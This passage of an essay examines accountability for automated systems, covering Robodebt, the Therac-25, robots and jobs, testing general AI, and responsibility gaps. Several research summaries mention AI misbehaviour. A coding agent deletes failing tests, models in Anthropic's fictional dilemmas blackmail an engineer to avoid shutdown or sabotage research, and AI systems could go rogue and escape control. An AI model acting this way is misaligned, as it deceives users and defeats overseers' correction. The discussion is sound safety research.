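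Averaging gives the right answer for a person with a steady income, but many people who receive benefits do not have one. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who wrote an expert report for the later inquiry, noted in The Conversation that students are especially likely to have uneven earnings because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. According to ANU Reporter, he had warned about the practice in 2017, when he thought the government couldn't possibly have done it.

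The Department of Human Services designed the scheme. In 2014, before the scheme began, the department found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from those that staff calculated manually, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023). Officials had seldom used averaging before the scheme, and usually did so when the recipient agreed or other information supported the result.

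The government eventually admitted in court that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested on averaging alone. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia put the unlawful demands at no less than A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each. The government recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors.

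Refunds could not undo all the damage. The New Daily (2026) reported that some people went without food or took their own lives. In June 2026, a judge approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million. The scheme had by then cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It mostly criticised the people involved. In 2014, a lawyer at the Department of Social Services had advised that debts calculated by averaging income might not be consistent with the law. According to the Attorney-General's Department, officials at Human Services then removed explicit references to averaging from drafts. The proposal that went to ministers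 in March 2015 stated that the way the department assessed income would not change. The Commission concluded that one official had deliberately set out to mislead Cabinet. It also found that by early 2017 it was apparent that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal, yet the government defended it and attacked its critics in the media.

A clerk who applied Robodebt's rule by hand would have produced the same false debts. The scheme could be seen as more autonomous than it sounds, since it reduced the checking that staff had done, and automation did help officials apply a bad rule to hundreds of thousands of people. But it still relied heavily on people, and its online component failed so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to answer enquiries.

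### How responsibility gets lost

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in 1996 that reliance on computers was eroding accountability. In her account, people deserve blame for a harm if they caused it through a faulty action, and are accountable if they step forward to answer for it. She described four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies these barriers to machine learning, but none of the four depends on a machine that learns or acts alone.

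Nissenbaum called one barrier to accountability the problem of **many hands**. When many people contribute to a system, the most visible cause of an accident is often far from the decisions that led to it. In Tyler, the most visible cause was an operator correcting a typing error, but the important decisions were made by the programmer, the managers who relied on software for safety and the analysts who ignored programming errors. A single programmer wrote the Therac-25's software, but it included routines from earlier machines, and AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that some came from the Therac-20. Hospitals knew little about each other's accidents, and American rules at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report them.

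With Robodebt, one department designed the scheme, another held the legal advice and the tax office supplied the data. This made it harder to find out who knew what, but the Commission worked through the emails and reached findings about individuals.

People can also treat **bugs** as inevitable, so that nobody has to answer for them. Leveson and Turner agree that "there will always be another bug", but conclude that engineers therefore have a duty to build machines that remain safe when one appears. Cooper and colleagues add that machine learning gives developers a more plausible version of the excuse. If a model detects tumours with 94% accuracy, its makers can describe every missed tumour as part of the expected 6%. Robodebt fits this barrier less well because its program correctly carried out a calculation that officials had chosen, so there may have been no bug to blame.

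A third barrier is **the computer as scapegoat**. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet is part of the cause but has no intentions. Most early accounts of the Therac-25 blamed only a software error. Leveson and Turner considered this misleading and even dangerous, because fixing one error left the unsafe design in place. The name "Robodebt" similarly suggests a runaway robot, although people chose the formula and kept using it after others told them it was wrong.

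Finally, **ownership without liability** means that companies claim strong property rights over software while refusing responsibility for the harm it does. AECL claimed proprietary rights over its software design. In one case, lawyers could get no information from the company about the programmer's training or experience, and the parties settled before anyone could question him under oath. Robodebt is a poor example of this barrier too, because the government eventually paid. But the money came from taxpayers, and the Commission tried to hold individuals to account separately, using a sealed chapter to refer some people to other bodies.

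In both cases, there were people who knew enough, or should have, and who had the power to act, so there was no responsibility gap. Their conduct is arguably worse because their duties, such as those a radiotherapy company owes its patients, were already well understood. The remedies were also familiar. The Royal Commission recommended that people affected by automated decisions should have a clear way to seek review, and that departments should publish the rules so that independent experts can examine them.

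### Industrial robots and local jobs

An industrial robot can take away people's livelihoods even when it works perfectly, whereas the Therac-25 and Robodebt did harm because they were badly designed. This makes job loss probably the largest social concern about fixed machines, and one of the oldest.

The best-known estimates come from *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020), which compared 722 American commuting zones, areas where people both live and work, between 1990 and 2007. There was little data on how many robots each zone had, so the paper estimated a zone's exposure to robots from its mix of industries. It multiplied each industry's share of local employment by the growth in robots per thousand workers in that industry, adjusted for the industry's own growth, and added up the results.

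If car makers add ten robots per thousand workers and no other industry adds any, a town with 20% of its workers in car factories has an exposure of 0.2 × 10 = 2, while a town with 2% has an exposure of 0.2. If robots reduce employment, it should fall more in the first town.

A difference between the towns could have other causes, such as a slump in American car sales. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used the spread of robots through the same industries in European countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting them. That spread is unlikely to reflect conditions in a particular American town. They also checked that the most exposed areas were not already following different trends before 1990, and tried to separate the effect of robots from the effects of Chinese imports and other technology.

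They found that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of an area's population in work by about 0.39 percentage points, and wages by about 0.77%, relative to less exposed areas. Because areas trade with each other, cheaper goods from a robot-using town also benefit people elsewhere. After allowing for this, they estimated that the national reductions were 0.2 percentage points for employment and 0.42% for wages. These national estimates depend more on their economic model than the local ones do. The national employment estimate implies a loss of around 400,000 jobs, which is a small fraction of American employment but was serious for the towns that had most of the robots.

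In Germany, by contrast, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) found in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* that new service jobs fully offset the manufacturing jobs robots displaced. Many existing workers took on new tasks at the same plant, and most of the harm fell on young people entering the labour market. The same kind of machine can therefore have quite different effects depending on the employers and institutions around it.

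### Would a flexible system leave workers anywhere to go?

A welding robot takes over only welding, so the welder may be able to inspect finished parts, drive a delivery van or retrain as a bookkeeper. Automation has also tended to create new tasks, such as maintaining the robots. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's wider theory of automation, such tasks help restore demand for the labour that machines displace.

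Flexible systems could close off these routes. If one system can inspect the parts, plan the deliveries and keep the books, a displaced worker has fewer tasks to move to. When employers invent a new task, they might give it to the system straight away. On this argument, how many jobs a system replaces today matters less than how many it could replace later.

There are some good replies. A system that can do a task in principle may be too expensive or unreliable to use in practice, or the law may forbid its use. Many jobs involve physical work in awkward places, and customers often want to deal with a person. Even if a machine is better than people at everything, it may make economic sense to use it where its advantage is greatest and leave other work to people, provided that computing power remains scarce. But the American evidence also suggests that narrow machines can do more harm than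 the contrast with them implies. Industrial robots left most of the economy's tasks untouched, yet employment in exposed areas still fell, presumably because a welder with a house and family in Michigan cannot easily take a job as a van driver in another state.

Early studies of generative AI disagree about whether it has begun to displace workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, and found a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The decline among young workers remained after they accounted for shocks that affected whole firms.

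In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots were widespread, but their average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out large ones. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Massenkoff and McCrory of the AI company Anthropic reported no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed American workers since late 2022, though they saw tentative signs of slower hiring of young people.

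These findings can be reconciled. A firm can stop recruiting juniors without dismissing anyone, so young people's employment can fall before average earnings or unemployment change. None of the studies tests the argument about flexible systems very directly. They mostly cover a period when people used AI as an assistant, before agents could complete tasks that take a skilled person many hours. They also measure whether exposed workers are losing jobs, but the argument is about whether those workers can find new ones. The argument raises a reasonable concern about the future, but labour market evidence for it is limited so far.

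### Does autonomy get too much attention?

Some critics think that talk of powerful autonomous machines draws attention away from harms like these. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written a well-known paper together on the dangers of language models, objected in 2023 to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They argued that the letter's focus on imagined future risks obscured harms that were already happening, and that responsibility lay with the people and companies that built and used the systems. This fits Nissenbaum's point about scapegoats, because people who picture the machine as an independent actor can more easily overlook the manager who bought it.

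The usual reply is that people can worry about both catastrophic and immediate harms, and some experimental evidence supports this. In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed news headlines to 10,800 people across three survey experiments. Headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat made people more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them more.

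A survey can't show whether the same is true of a regulator whose twenty inspectors must divide their time between benefits formulas and AI agents. But some safeguards apply to both kinds of system. In 1990, after the Therac-25 accidents, the United States began to require hospitals, as well as manufacturers, to report serious incidents with medical devices. Such reports help investigators connect related injuries, whether the machine follows a fixed program or chooses its own steps.

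## What changes when a system must act in situations nobody foresaw?

AECL could have found the Therac-25's fatal error in advance, since the machine did only one job and its engineers knew what operators would type. The makers of a flexible system lack this advantage because they don't know everything people will use it for. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that this makes the safety of general systems a different kind of problem.

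### From the toaster to Deep Blue

A toaster's designer imagines bread and what the heating element will do to it. The designers of a nuclear reactor imagine valves failing, computers failing and the core heating up, and they build the reactor so that none of these becomes a catastrophe. The toaster's purpose exists only in its designer's mind, so if somebody puts a cloth in it, the element heats the cloth and may set it on fire.

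Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, also did only one job, but its programmers could not have built it by foreseeing every situation it would face. They would have had to store a move for every possible position, and there are far too many positions. They would also have had to choose those moves themselves, and they were not good enough at chess to beat Kasparov.

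Deep Blue's programmers wrote a program that searched ahead through possible moves and replies. They gave up the ability to predict how it would respond when, say, Kasparov attacked its king, but they could predict that its moves would tend to lead to winning positions. Similarly, a beginner who plays a grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's next move but is fairly sure who will win. Such predictions are only about tendencies. Deep Blue lost one of the six games in 1997 and drew three, and it had lost a match to Kasparov the year before.

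Chess also makes outcomes unusually easy to define because its rules specify exactly what counts as a win. Deep Blue could only choose legal moves, whereas a coding agent told to make a program pass its tests can either repair the program or delete the failing tests. Either way, the user gets a program with no failing tests. To know whether to trust the result, the user needs to know which of these the agent was trying to do.

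### Thousands of settings

Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person can learn to do both by watching them. People have even walked on the Moon, although none of their ancestors ever had to deal with a vacuum. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that people do millions of different things to feed themselves. Ploughing a field and writing an insurance policy require almost entirely different movements, but a person can do either to get food.

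They think safe behaviour in a general system would be similar. Developers couldn't list the permitted movements for thousands of different settings, so they would have to define safe behaviour as behaviour whose consequences don't harm people. To meet this specification, a system would have to predict the consequences of its actions and use those predictions to avoid harm, which a toaster can't do.

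Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an engineer who promises that an aeroplane's design is very safe but has no idea how it will fly, or whether it will flap its wings or fill itself with helium. The promise sounds odd, but they doubt that anyone could offer a better guarantee for a general intelligence that solves unforeseen problems. Such a promise is worth something only if engineers can check the design with a method that would reject an unsafe system.

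They draw three conclusions about how the ethics of such systems differs from the ethics of machines that do not think:

1. Even if the programmers do everything right, nobody may be able to predict what the system will do in a particular case, apart from predicting that it will be safe.
2. Safety is harder to verify, because engineers must check what the system is trying to do and can't check its behaviour in every setting.
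3. Engineers must treat ethical thinking itself as something to design.

Unpredictable actions become a moral problem when the possible actions include dangerous ones. A machine that shuffles cards is unpredictable but harmless. Unpredictability also makes it harder to blame the designers, and the philosopher Andreas Matthias based an argument about learning machines on this difficulty.

The conclusion about verification is incomplete, because an agent that searches only for harmless actions can still do harm if it predicts badly. Deep Blue could calculate exactly what position each move would produce, but an agent that reorganises a hospital's appointments can't calculate how every patient will react. Engineers would have to check its predictions as well as its aims. The conclusion about ethical thinking depends on the system acting across many domains with nobody to stop it. If developers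 restrict its actions, or someone supervises it as it works, they may be able to rely less on its judgement.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom had earlier made a stronger claim about superintelligence, which he defined as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He called its ethical issues "quite distinct from any ethical problems arising in current automation". He wrote that a superintelligence might be the last invention people ever needed to make, and might be able to defeat any attempt to change its goals. He thought a general superintelligence would be able to make its own plans, whereas specialised ones might think only about a restricted set of problems.

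Many of Bostrom's reasons depend on how powerful the system would be. An agent that books flights and edits spreadsheets is flexible but not unstoppable, so someone could accept everything he wrote about superintelligence and still think this agent raises only familiar questions. The argument he later made with Yudkowsky applies to more systems, because it requires only that the designers cannot list the situations in which the system will act.

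### How many cases would a tester have to try?

Suppose a machine has ten yes-or-no inputs, such as switches and door sensors, and no memory. Its inputs can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. A technician who spent ten seconds on each combination could test them all in under three hours.

With sixty two-valued inputs there are 2⁶⁰ cases, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. A computer that ran a million tests a second would need roughly 36,500 years to test them all. If the input is instead a fifty-word request from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000⁵⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ possible strings. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰ made sense, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ sensible requests, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

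An engineer can sometimes prove how a machine will behave even when there are too many possible situations to test. If a machine has sixty sensors and a circuit that cuts the power whenever any of them switches on, an engineer can prove from the circuit diagram that it will do so in every case. But a proof requires an exact statement of what the machine should do, and nobody has one for every fifty-word request that an AI system could receive.

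Engineers can sometimes test a small program on every possible input. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) reports that this is now possible for some meaningful algorithms. For example, a function that takes a single 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and a computer testing a million a second would finish in about 72 minutes. But testing every input covers every case only if the machine has no memory. The Therac-25's operators could type the same letters safely or fatally, depending on how fast they typed, so a list of keystrokes would not have captured every case.

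### What a sample can show

When testers can't try every case, they can try a random sample. If a system fails on a proportion *p* of requests, the chance that it passes *n* independent random tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is one in a million and *n* is 4.61 million, this chance is about 1%. If all 4.61 million tests pass, testers can be 99% confident that the failure rate is no more than one in a million.

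This calculation does not depend on how many requests are possible. There are too many to test them all, but a random sample of the same size is as informative about 10²⁰⁰ strings as about 10¹⁸, just as a pollster needs about as many respondents in a large country as in a small one.

A low failure rate can still mean many failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that developers test language models on hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use handle billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million produces a thousand failures. That might be acceptable if each failure is a clumsy sentence, but not if each one deletes a database.

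Even for some fixed systems, very low failure rates would take too long to measure by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a flight system that should have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this requirement would run for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before failing. Testers would expect to wait more than a million years to see a failure with one copy, or about 114 years with 10,000 copies.

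Aircraft makers can't do this. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) suggests a way to justify certifying a new aircraft anyway. Regulators initially need enough confidence for only the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, and can base it on careful development and flight tests. If those months pass without failures, that record supports confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet. This reasoning works well because an airliner keeps doing the same job, so it works less well for an AI agent if its users find new uses every month and its developer keeps replacing the model.

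The sample also has to resemble the situations the system will meet. Suppose a driverless taxi makes a serious error on one trip in 10,000 on dry roads and one in 100 on ice. If 1% of its test trips are on ice, its overall error rate is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about one in 5,000. In a city where 20% of trips are on ice, the rate is 0.8 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about one in 480. That is about ten times the rate found in the test, even though the taxi is the same and the test was accurate for the conditions where it took place.

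*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes how testers can correct for this by estimating how often each condition occurs and reweighting the results. This works for a known condition such as ice, but testers can't give the right weight to a condition that nobody has thought of. Even known conditions can be hard to sample if people are trying to make the system fail. For example, someone who wants a chatbot to explain how to make a poison may rewrite the request until it works.

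Testers also need to recognise a failure when they see one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) warns that a long run of passes may mean only that the checking method misses failures, and that a few failures can give an assessor more confidence. This is a serious worry with an agent that writes a forty-page legal summary, because the checker may have to read all the documents again, but less so with a lift, since anyone can see whether it stopped at the right floor.

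Jones and colleagues found a way to learn more from a small sample. They measured each query's probability of producing a harmful answer, which can be above zero even when a model usually refuses the query. They then fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a test set and extended it to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set. With 100 to 1,000 test queries, they forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The method is useful for spotting rare failures early, but it assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution.

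Some situations are also unsafe to include in a test. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue. Developers can't safely give a system real chances to escape their control and count how often it takes them, so they have to infer what it would do from other evidence, such as how it behaves when it has no such chance.

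### Narrow systems meet surprises too

A critic could object that this is a matter of degree. The cloth surprised the toaster's designer, and a smuggler can surprise the makers of a luggage scanner. A driverless taxi has one job, but it may encounter a fallen mattress or a parade. These examples suggest that a system's range of tasks matters less than how much its makers control its surroundings. A welding robot in a cage meets few surprises because the factory keeps them out, and a general language model would also meet few if it read only entries from a fixed menu.

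I think narrow systems and general agents differ in what engineers can do about surprises. A narrow system often has a safe response that works even if the system can't identify what has happened. A radiotherapy machine can cut off the beam, and a taxi can usually slow down and stop. A general agent can stop too, but it is harder to write a rule for when it should, and stopping halfway through moving a company's records may leave them in a worse state than finishing would.

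The critic is right that there is no sharp line, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky partly concede this when they write that even Deep Blue doesn't fit the toaster pattern. But a large enough difference in degree can force engineers to use different methods. A technician can check all of 1,024 cases but not all of 10²⁰⁰, even though no sharp line separates the two numbers.

Another objection is that a flexible system may cope with surprises better than a fixed one. Suppose a council's program sorts letters by keyword. Someone writes, "I am withdrawing my complaint because I can't go on living", and the program files the letter under complaints. A general language model would probably identify the letter as urgent. It was trained on a vast range of text, so a letter that is new to the council may resemble many in its training data.

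This is a strong objection to the idea that fixed systems are safer just because they are predictable, since a program that predictably misfiles a suicide note is still a bad program. But how each system fails matters as well as how often. Suppose the keyword program mishandles five out of every 100 unfamiliar letters and the general model mishandles one. If the model can also send replies, its one mistake might be to promise somebody a house. The keyword program would be the better choice if that mistake did more than five times as much damage as a misfiled letter.

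### Can confinement restore the simple case?

The council could get some of the benefits of both by letting the general model only choose one of four trays. Its inputs would be as varied as before, but managers could list everything it could do and plan for letters that ended up in the wrong tray. For example, they could have a clerk go through the complaints every afternoon. This restores much of the simple case, because managers can limit the damage without foreseeing every letter.

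Restricting the model to a fixed set of trays solves only part of the problem. If no tray is for emergencies, a model that recognises an emergency can't act on it. The restriction also doesn't ensure that decisions are fair. A bank could limit a general model to answering "approve" or "refuse", and it would still have to explain its refusals to applicants.

Instructing a model to stay within a task is a weaker way to confine it, because the model keeps its other abilities. If a railway company tells a general model to discuss only train times, a determined passenger may still persuade it to do other things. Developers can also try to remove abilities from the model. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a method for putting potentially dangerous knowledge into separate modules of a language model, which developers can then switch on or off. A model without that knowledge can still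 make harmful mistakes, such as deleting the wrong file.

The most reliable way to confine a system is generally to limit what it can do outside itself. But people often buy a general agent because they want it to do things they haven't listed.

### Does good behaviour carry over to new situations?

If developers cannot list the situations an agent will meet, they have to hope that what it learns in training will carry over to situations they did not foresee. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tested how well this works for alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend.

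*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used fictional dilemmas in which a model working as an agent could reach its goal by unethical means. In one, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could blackmail the engineer. In others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

Nearly all the safety training Anthropic gave Claude 4 consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. That had been enough for earlier models used mainly for chat. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that gaps in this training were largely responsible for the agent's misbehaviour. What it had learned about how to behave in a chat did not carry over well enough to situations where it could send emails and take other actions.

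Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced dilemmas much like those in the test and declined to do the unethical thing. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included careful reasoning about ethics, it fell to about 3%.

The researchers then trained the model on examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. These examples were much less like the test, because the model did not have to act in them. Training on them still matched the best results from the dilemmas that resembled the test, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a separate, broader assessment. The quality of the advice was crucial, since the misbehaviour rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles.

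These results support Bostrom and Yudkowsky's view that engineers would have to work on ethical thinking itself. A model trained on thousands of correct refusals may learn little more than to refuse in similar stories, but it seems to learn something from explanations that it can use in other situations. However, the experiments mostly used two older, smaller models, and the researchers don't fully understand why the methods work. They also warn that a model that scores zero on their tests could still act harmfully in situations the tests don't cover.

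*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides further encouraging evidence. AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is weaker evidence about failures nobody has identified, however, because researchers already knew how to measure all ten.

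In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how an AI should behave, then gave them the usual alignment training. Two models could receive identical alignment training and still end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. A developer who looked only at the examples of good behaviour in the alignment training could not have known which values each model would apply in a new situation.

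In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, on behalf of an Anthropic research team, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, who found that some training carried over and some did not, but it suggests that their more successful methods have not solved the problem. Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested, which makes test results harder to interpret.

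Researchers therefore want ways to check a model's aims other than watching its behavior. Lindsey's team studies the activity inside models, partly because it worries that models' written reasoning will become a less reliable guide as they do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, to use the structure of what a model has learned to estimate how often it would fail catastrophically, even if no test has produced such a failure. This would resemble the inspection of a system's design that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had in mind, but Winer presents the method as something researchers hope to achieve and says they still have to develop its main ingredients.

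## Can a learning machine do harm for which nobody is responsible?

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argues that learning machines can do harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. He imagines an office lift that learns from the traffic in its building and adjusts its own settings to shorten people's waits. One day it leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which causes a large financial loss. The manufacturer built the lift competently, the building's staff ran it as the manual instructed, and nobody decided to leave him there.

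The lift does only one job, and the harm it causes is small. The Therac-25 did far more damage, but investigators could trace its overdoses to decisions people had made. The lift is a harder case because it keeps learning after delivery.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias starts with how we usually assign responsibility for machines. The manufacturer describes in a manual what the machine will do, and an operator who relies on the manual takes over control from the manufacturer. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the user had no reason to expect an explosion and so could not control it. Sometimes nobody is responsible. If a vehicle on Mars falls into a hole while a NASA technician is steering it through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive,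 we don't blame the technician, and society bears the loss.

Matthias thinks that learning machines will make such cases common. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it.
2. To control what a machine does, a person must be able to predict it and choose what to do in the light of that prediction.
3. Neither the maker nor the operator can predict what a machine that learns in use will do in a particular situation.
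4. So neither of them controls what it does, and neither is responsible for the harm that results.
5. Nobody else is responsible either, so there is a responsibility gap.

He supports the claim about prediction with the example of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts itself according to the results. He imagines a tower with ninety floors and sixteen lifts. If a conference takes place on the 34th floor for a week, the system should learn to keep idle lifts waiting there, and when the conference ends it should learn to stop. It can learn this only by trial and error, so it will make some mistakes. An engineer who removed every possibility of error would also remove the system's ability to learn. Mathematicians might be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the minimum, but nobody could use that proof to predict what the lifts will do on a particular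 day.

He attributes this to a gradual loss of control. A programmer who writes every instruction can find the faulty one. An expert system draws conclusions from stored rules. Its programmer may not know in what order it will apply them, but can still read and correct them. A neural network stores what it has learned as many numbers, so its designer has to infer its behaviour from tests. If the network also learns in use, the tests go out of date because the numbers keep changing.

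Matthias rejects the suggestion that a person should check each decision. Nobody can follow sixteen lifts in real time, and a hospital in a remote area may want a program to diagnose lung cancer because it has no pathologist. He also thinks people will not give up such machines, so society must either blame people unjustly or find a new way to deal with the responsibility gap.

In a footnote, he accepts that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling this type of lift without properly advertising its dangers. He sets this aside as a different point, but many of his critics start from it. He also treats moral responsibility and legal liability together for most of the paper, although one can exist without the other.

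Most current AI models do not learn during use the way the lift does. But the argument requires only that nobody can predict the machine's behaviour. If the argument holds for the lift, it probably also holds for many flexible systems that never learn after delivery, because their makers cannot list every situation the systems will meet.

### Weapons, retribution and four kinds of gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in 2007. Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, explains that Sparrow considered whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine itself could be responsible when such a weapon does wrong, and rejected all three. He argued that the more autonomous a weapon is, the more it can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, until the link between the programmers and the result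 is "broken by the autonomy of the system".

Matthias thought people would have to live with responsibility gaps, while Sparrow concluded that using autonomous weapons was unethical because nobody could be responsible for what they did. Sparrow's conclusion is more plausible for killing than for minor harms. It would be strange to ban learning lifts because nobody can be blamed for a half-hour delay, but soldiers and civilians can reasonably demand that someone answer for deaths in war.

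In 2016, John Danaher described a more specific problem that he called a retribution gap. People who have suffered a serious wrong often want the wrongdoer punished. If a robot kills someone and no person deserves punishment for it, that desire has no proper target. An apology and some money would probably satisfy the executive but might not satisfy a bereaved family, and public anger could fall on a technician who did nothing wrong.

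*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that there are gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, each with different causes. If nobody deserves blame for the executive's wait, there is a gap in culpability. If the building manager cannot explain to him why it happened, there is a gap in moral accountability. If the lift is in a public hospital and officials cannot explain its behaviour to citizens or inspectors, there is a gap in public accountability. Active responsibility is forward-looking, and it is missing if engineers and managers stop seeing it as their job to prevent long waits because the lift is supposed to look after itself.

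Separating the gaps helps because a remedy for one may do nothing about the others. An insurance payment to the executive would not help the manager explain what happened, and a perfect explanation would not show that anyone was to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise both "fatalism", which treats the problem as new and intractable, and "deflationism", which dismisses it as false. They also criticise "solutionism", the hope that a new technical or legal tool will be enough. They propose designing whole systems of people and machines for meaningful human control.

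### Responsibility without prediction

Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, reject the claim that responsibility always requires control. Parents sometimes have to answer for damage their children do, pet owners for their animals, and factory owners for their workers. In such cases, people decide which kinds of damage society can accept and how to distribute the compensation, rather than starting with a search for someone who controlled the outcome. One traditional principle is that whoever benefits from an activity should also bear its burdens. Under this principle, the lift's manufacturer could pay for the damage when its lifts learn badly, because it profits from selling lifts that learn.

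This reply addresses the executive's financial loss but not blame. Marino and Tamburrini accept that arguments about moral responsibility commonly require control, and they say any gap that depends on this requirement is a gap in moral responsibility only. A father who pays for a window his daughter broke may have done nothing wrong. If Matthias's argument succeeds, the lift maker could likewise owe compensation without deserving blame.

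Other critics have tried to show that somebody does deserve criticism. As Johnson reports, Nagenborg and colleagues argued in 2008 that engineers have a professional responsibility for the machines they make, even ones they cannot control. An engineer can have a duty to limit how long any wait may become, but not to prevent every long wait, since nobody could fulfil that duty.

Suppose that 1,000 people use the lifts each day and that each waited 60 seconds under the old system. The new system learns to serve the busy floors so well that 990 people wait only 40 seconds, but the other ten, on a quiet floor, wait half an hour each. The average wait still falls, to (990 × 40 + 10 × 1,800) / 1,000 = 57.6 seconds. A system whose only goal is a short average wait will therefore choose an arrangement that any sensible building manager would reject.

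The designers couldn't have predicted which floor would suffer, or when. But they could easily have predicted that a goal based on the average wait would leave a few people waiting a very long time. They could, for example, have added a fixed rule that sends the nearest lift to any call unanswered for five minutes, and kept the learning program from changing that rule. If they left it out through carelessness, they are at least partly to blame for the executive's half hour. If they included it and an extraordinary coincidence made it fail, the wait looks like ordinary bad luck.

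Matthias considered the reply that makers can predict a machine's behaviour statistically, and answered that knowing that 97% of lifts perform close to the optimum is no guarantee against errors. He is right, but responsibility does not usually require a guarantee or a prediction of the exact event. Someone who throws bricks off a roof is responsible for the injuries they cause, even though they can't predict whom they will hit.

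In 2019, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich made a similar point about military commanders, arguing that the case for a responsibility gap wrongly assumes they have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. Commanding can itself be a form of control. A commander cannot foresee every choice a soldier will make either, but can decide whether and where to send the soldier, and with what orders. By the same reasoning, the building manager has important control over the lift, because she can put it into service, restrict what it does or switch its learning off.

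The analogy has a weakness. A soldier who commits a crime is usually responsible for it, and the commander is responsible for giving bad orders or failing to supervise. If a machine replaces the soldier, nobody takes over the soldier's share of the responsibility. Someone who believes in responsibility gaps can therefore agree that the commander is responsible for using the weapon but deny that he is responsible for the particular killing.

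Suppose two managers install identical lifts without a limit on waiting times. One lift strands an executive and the other never strands anybody. Both managers took the same risk, so it is hard to see why one deserves more blame, but people would be angrier with the first. Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck, and it also arises when two drivers look at their phones and only one hits a child. If some responsibility for the outcome seems to belong to nobody in the lift case, the same seems true in many cases that involve no learning machines.

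### Can people choose to answer for a machine?

Johnson argues that technology alone could not create a responsibility gap. People would have to create and accept machines that nobody can understand or control, and they would also have to accept an arrangement in which nobody is responsible for those machines. Making the first decision does not commit anyone to the second.

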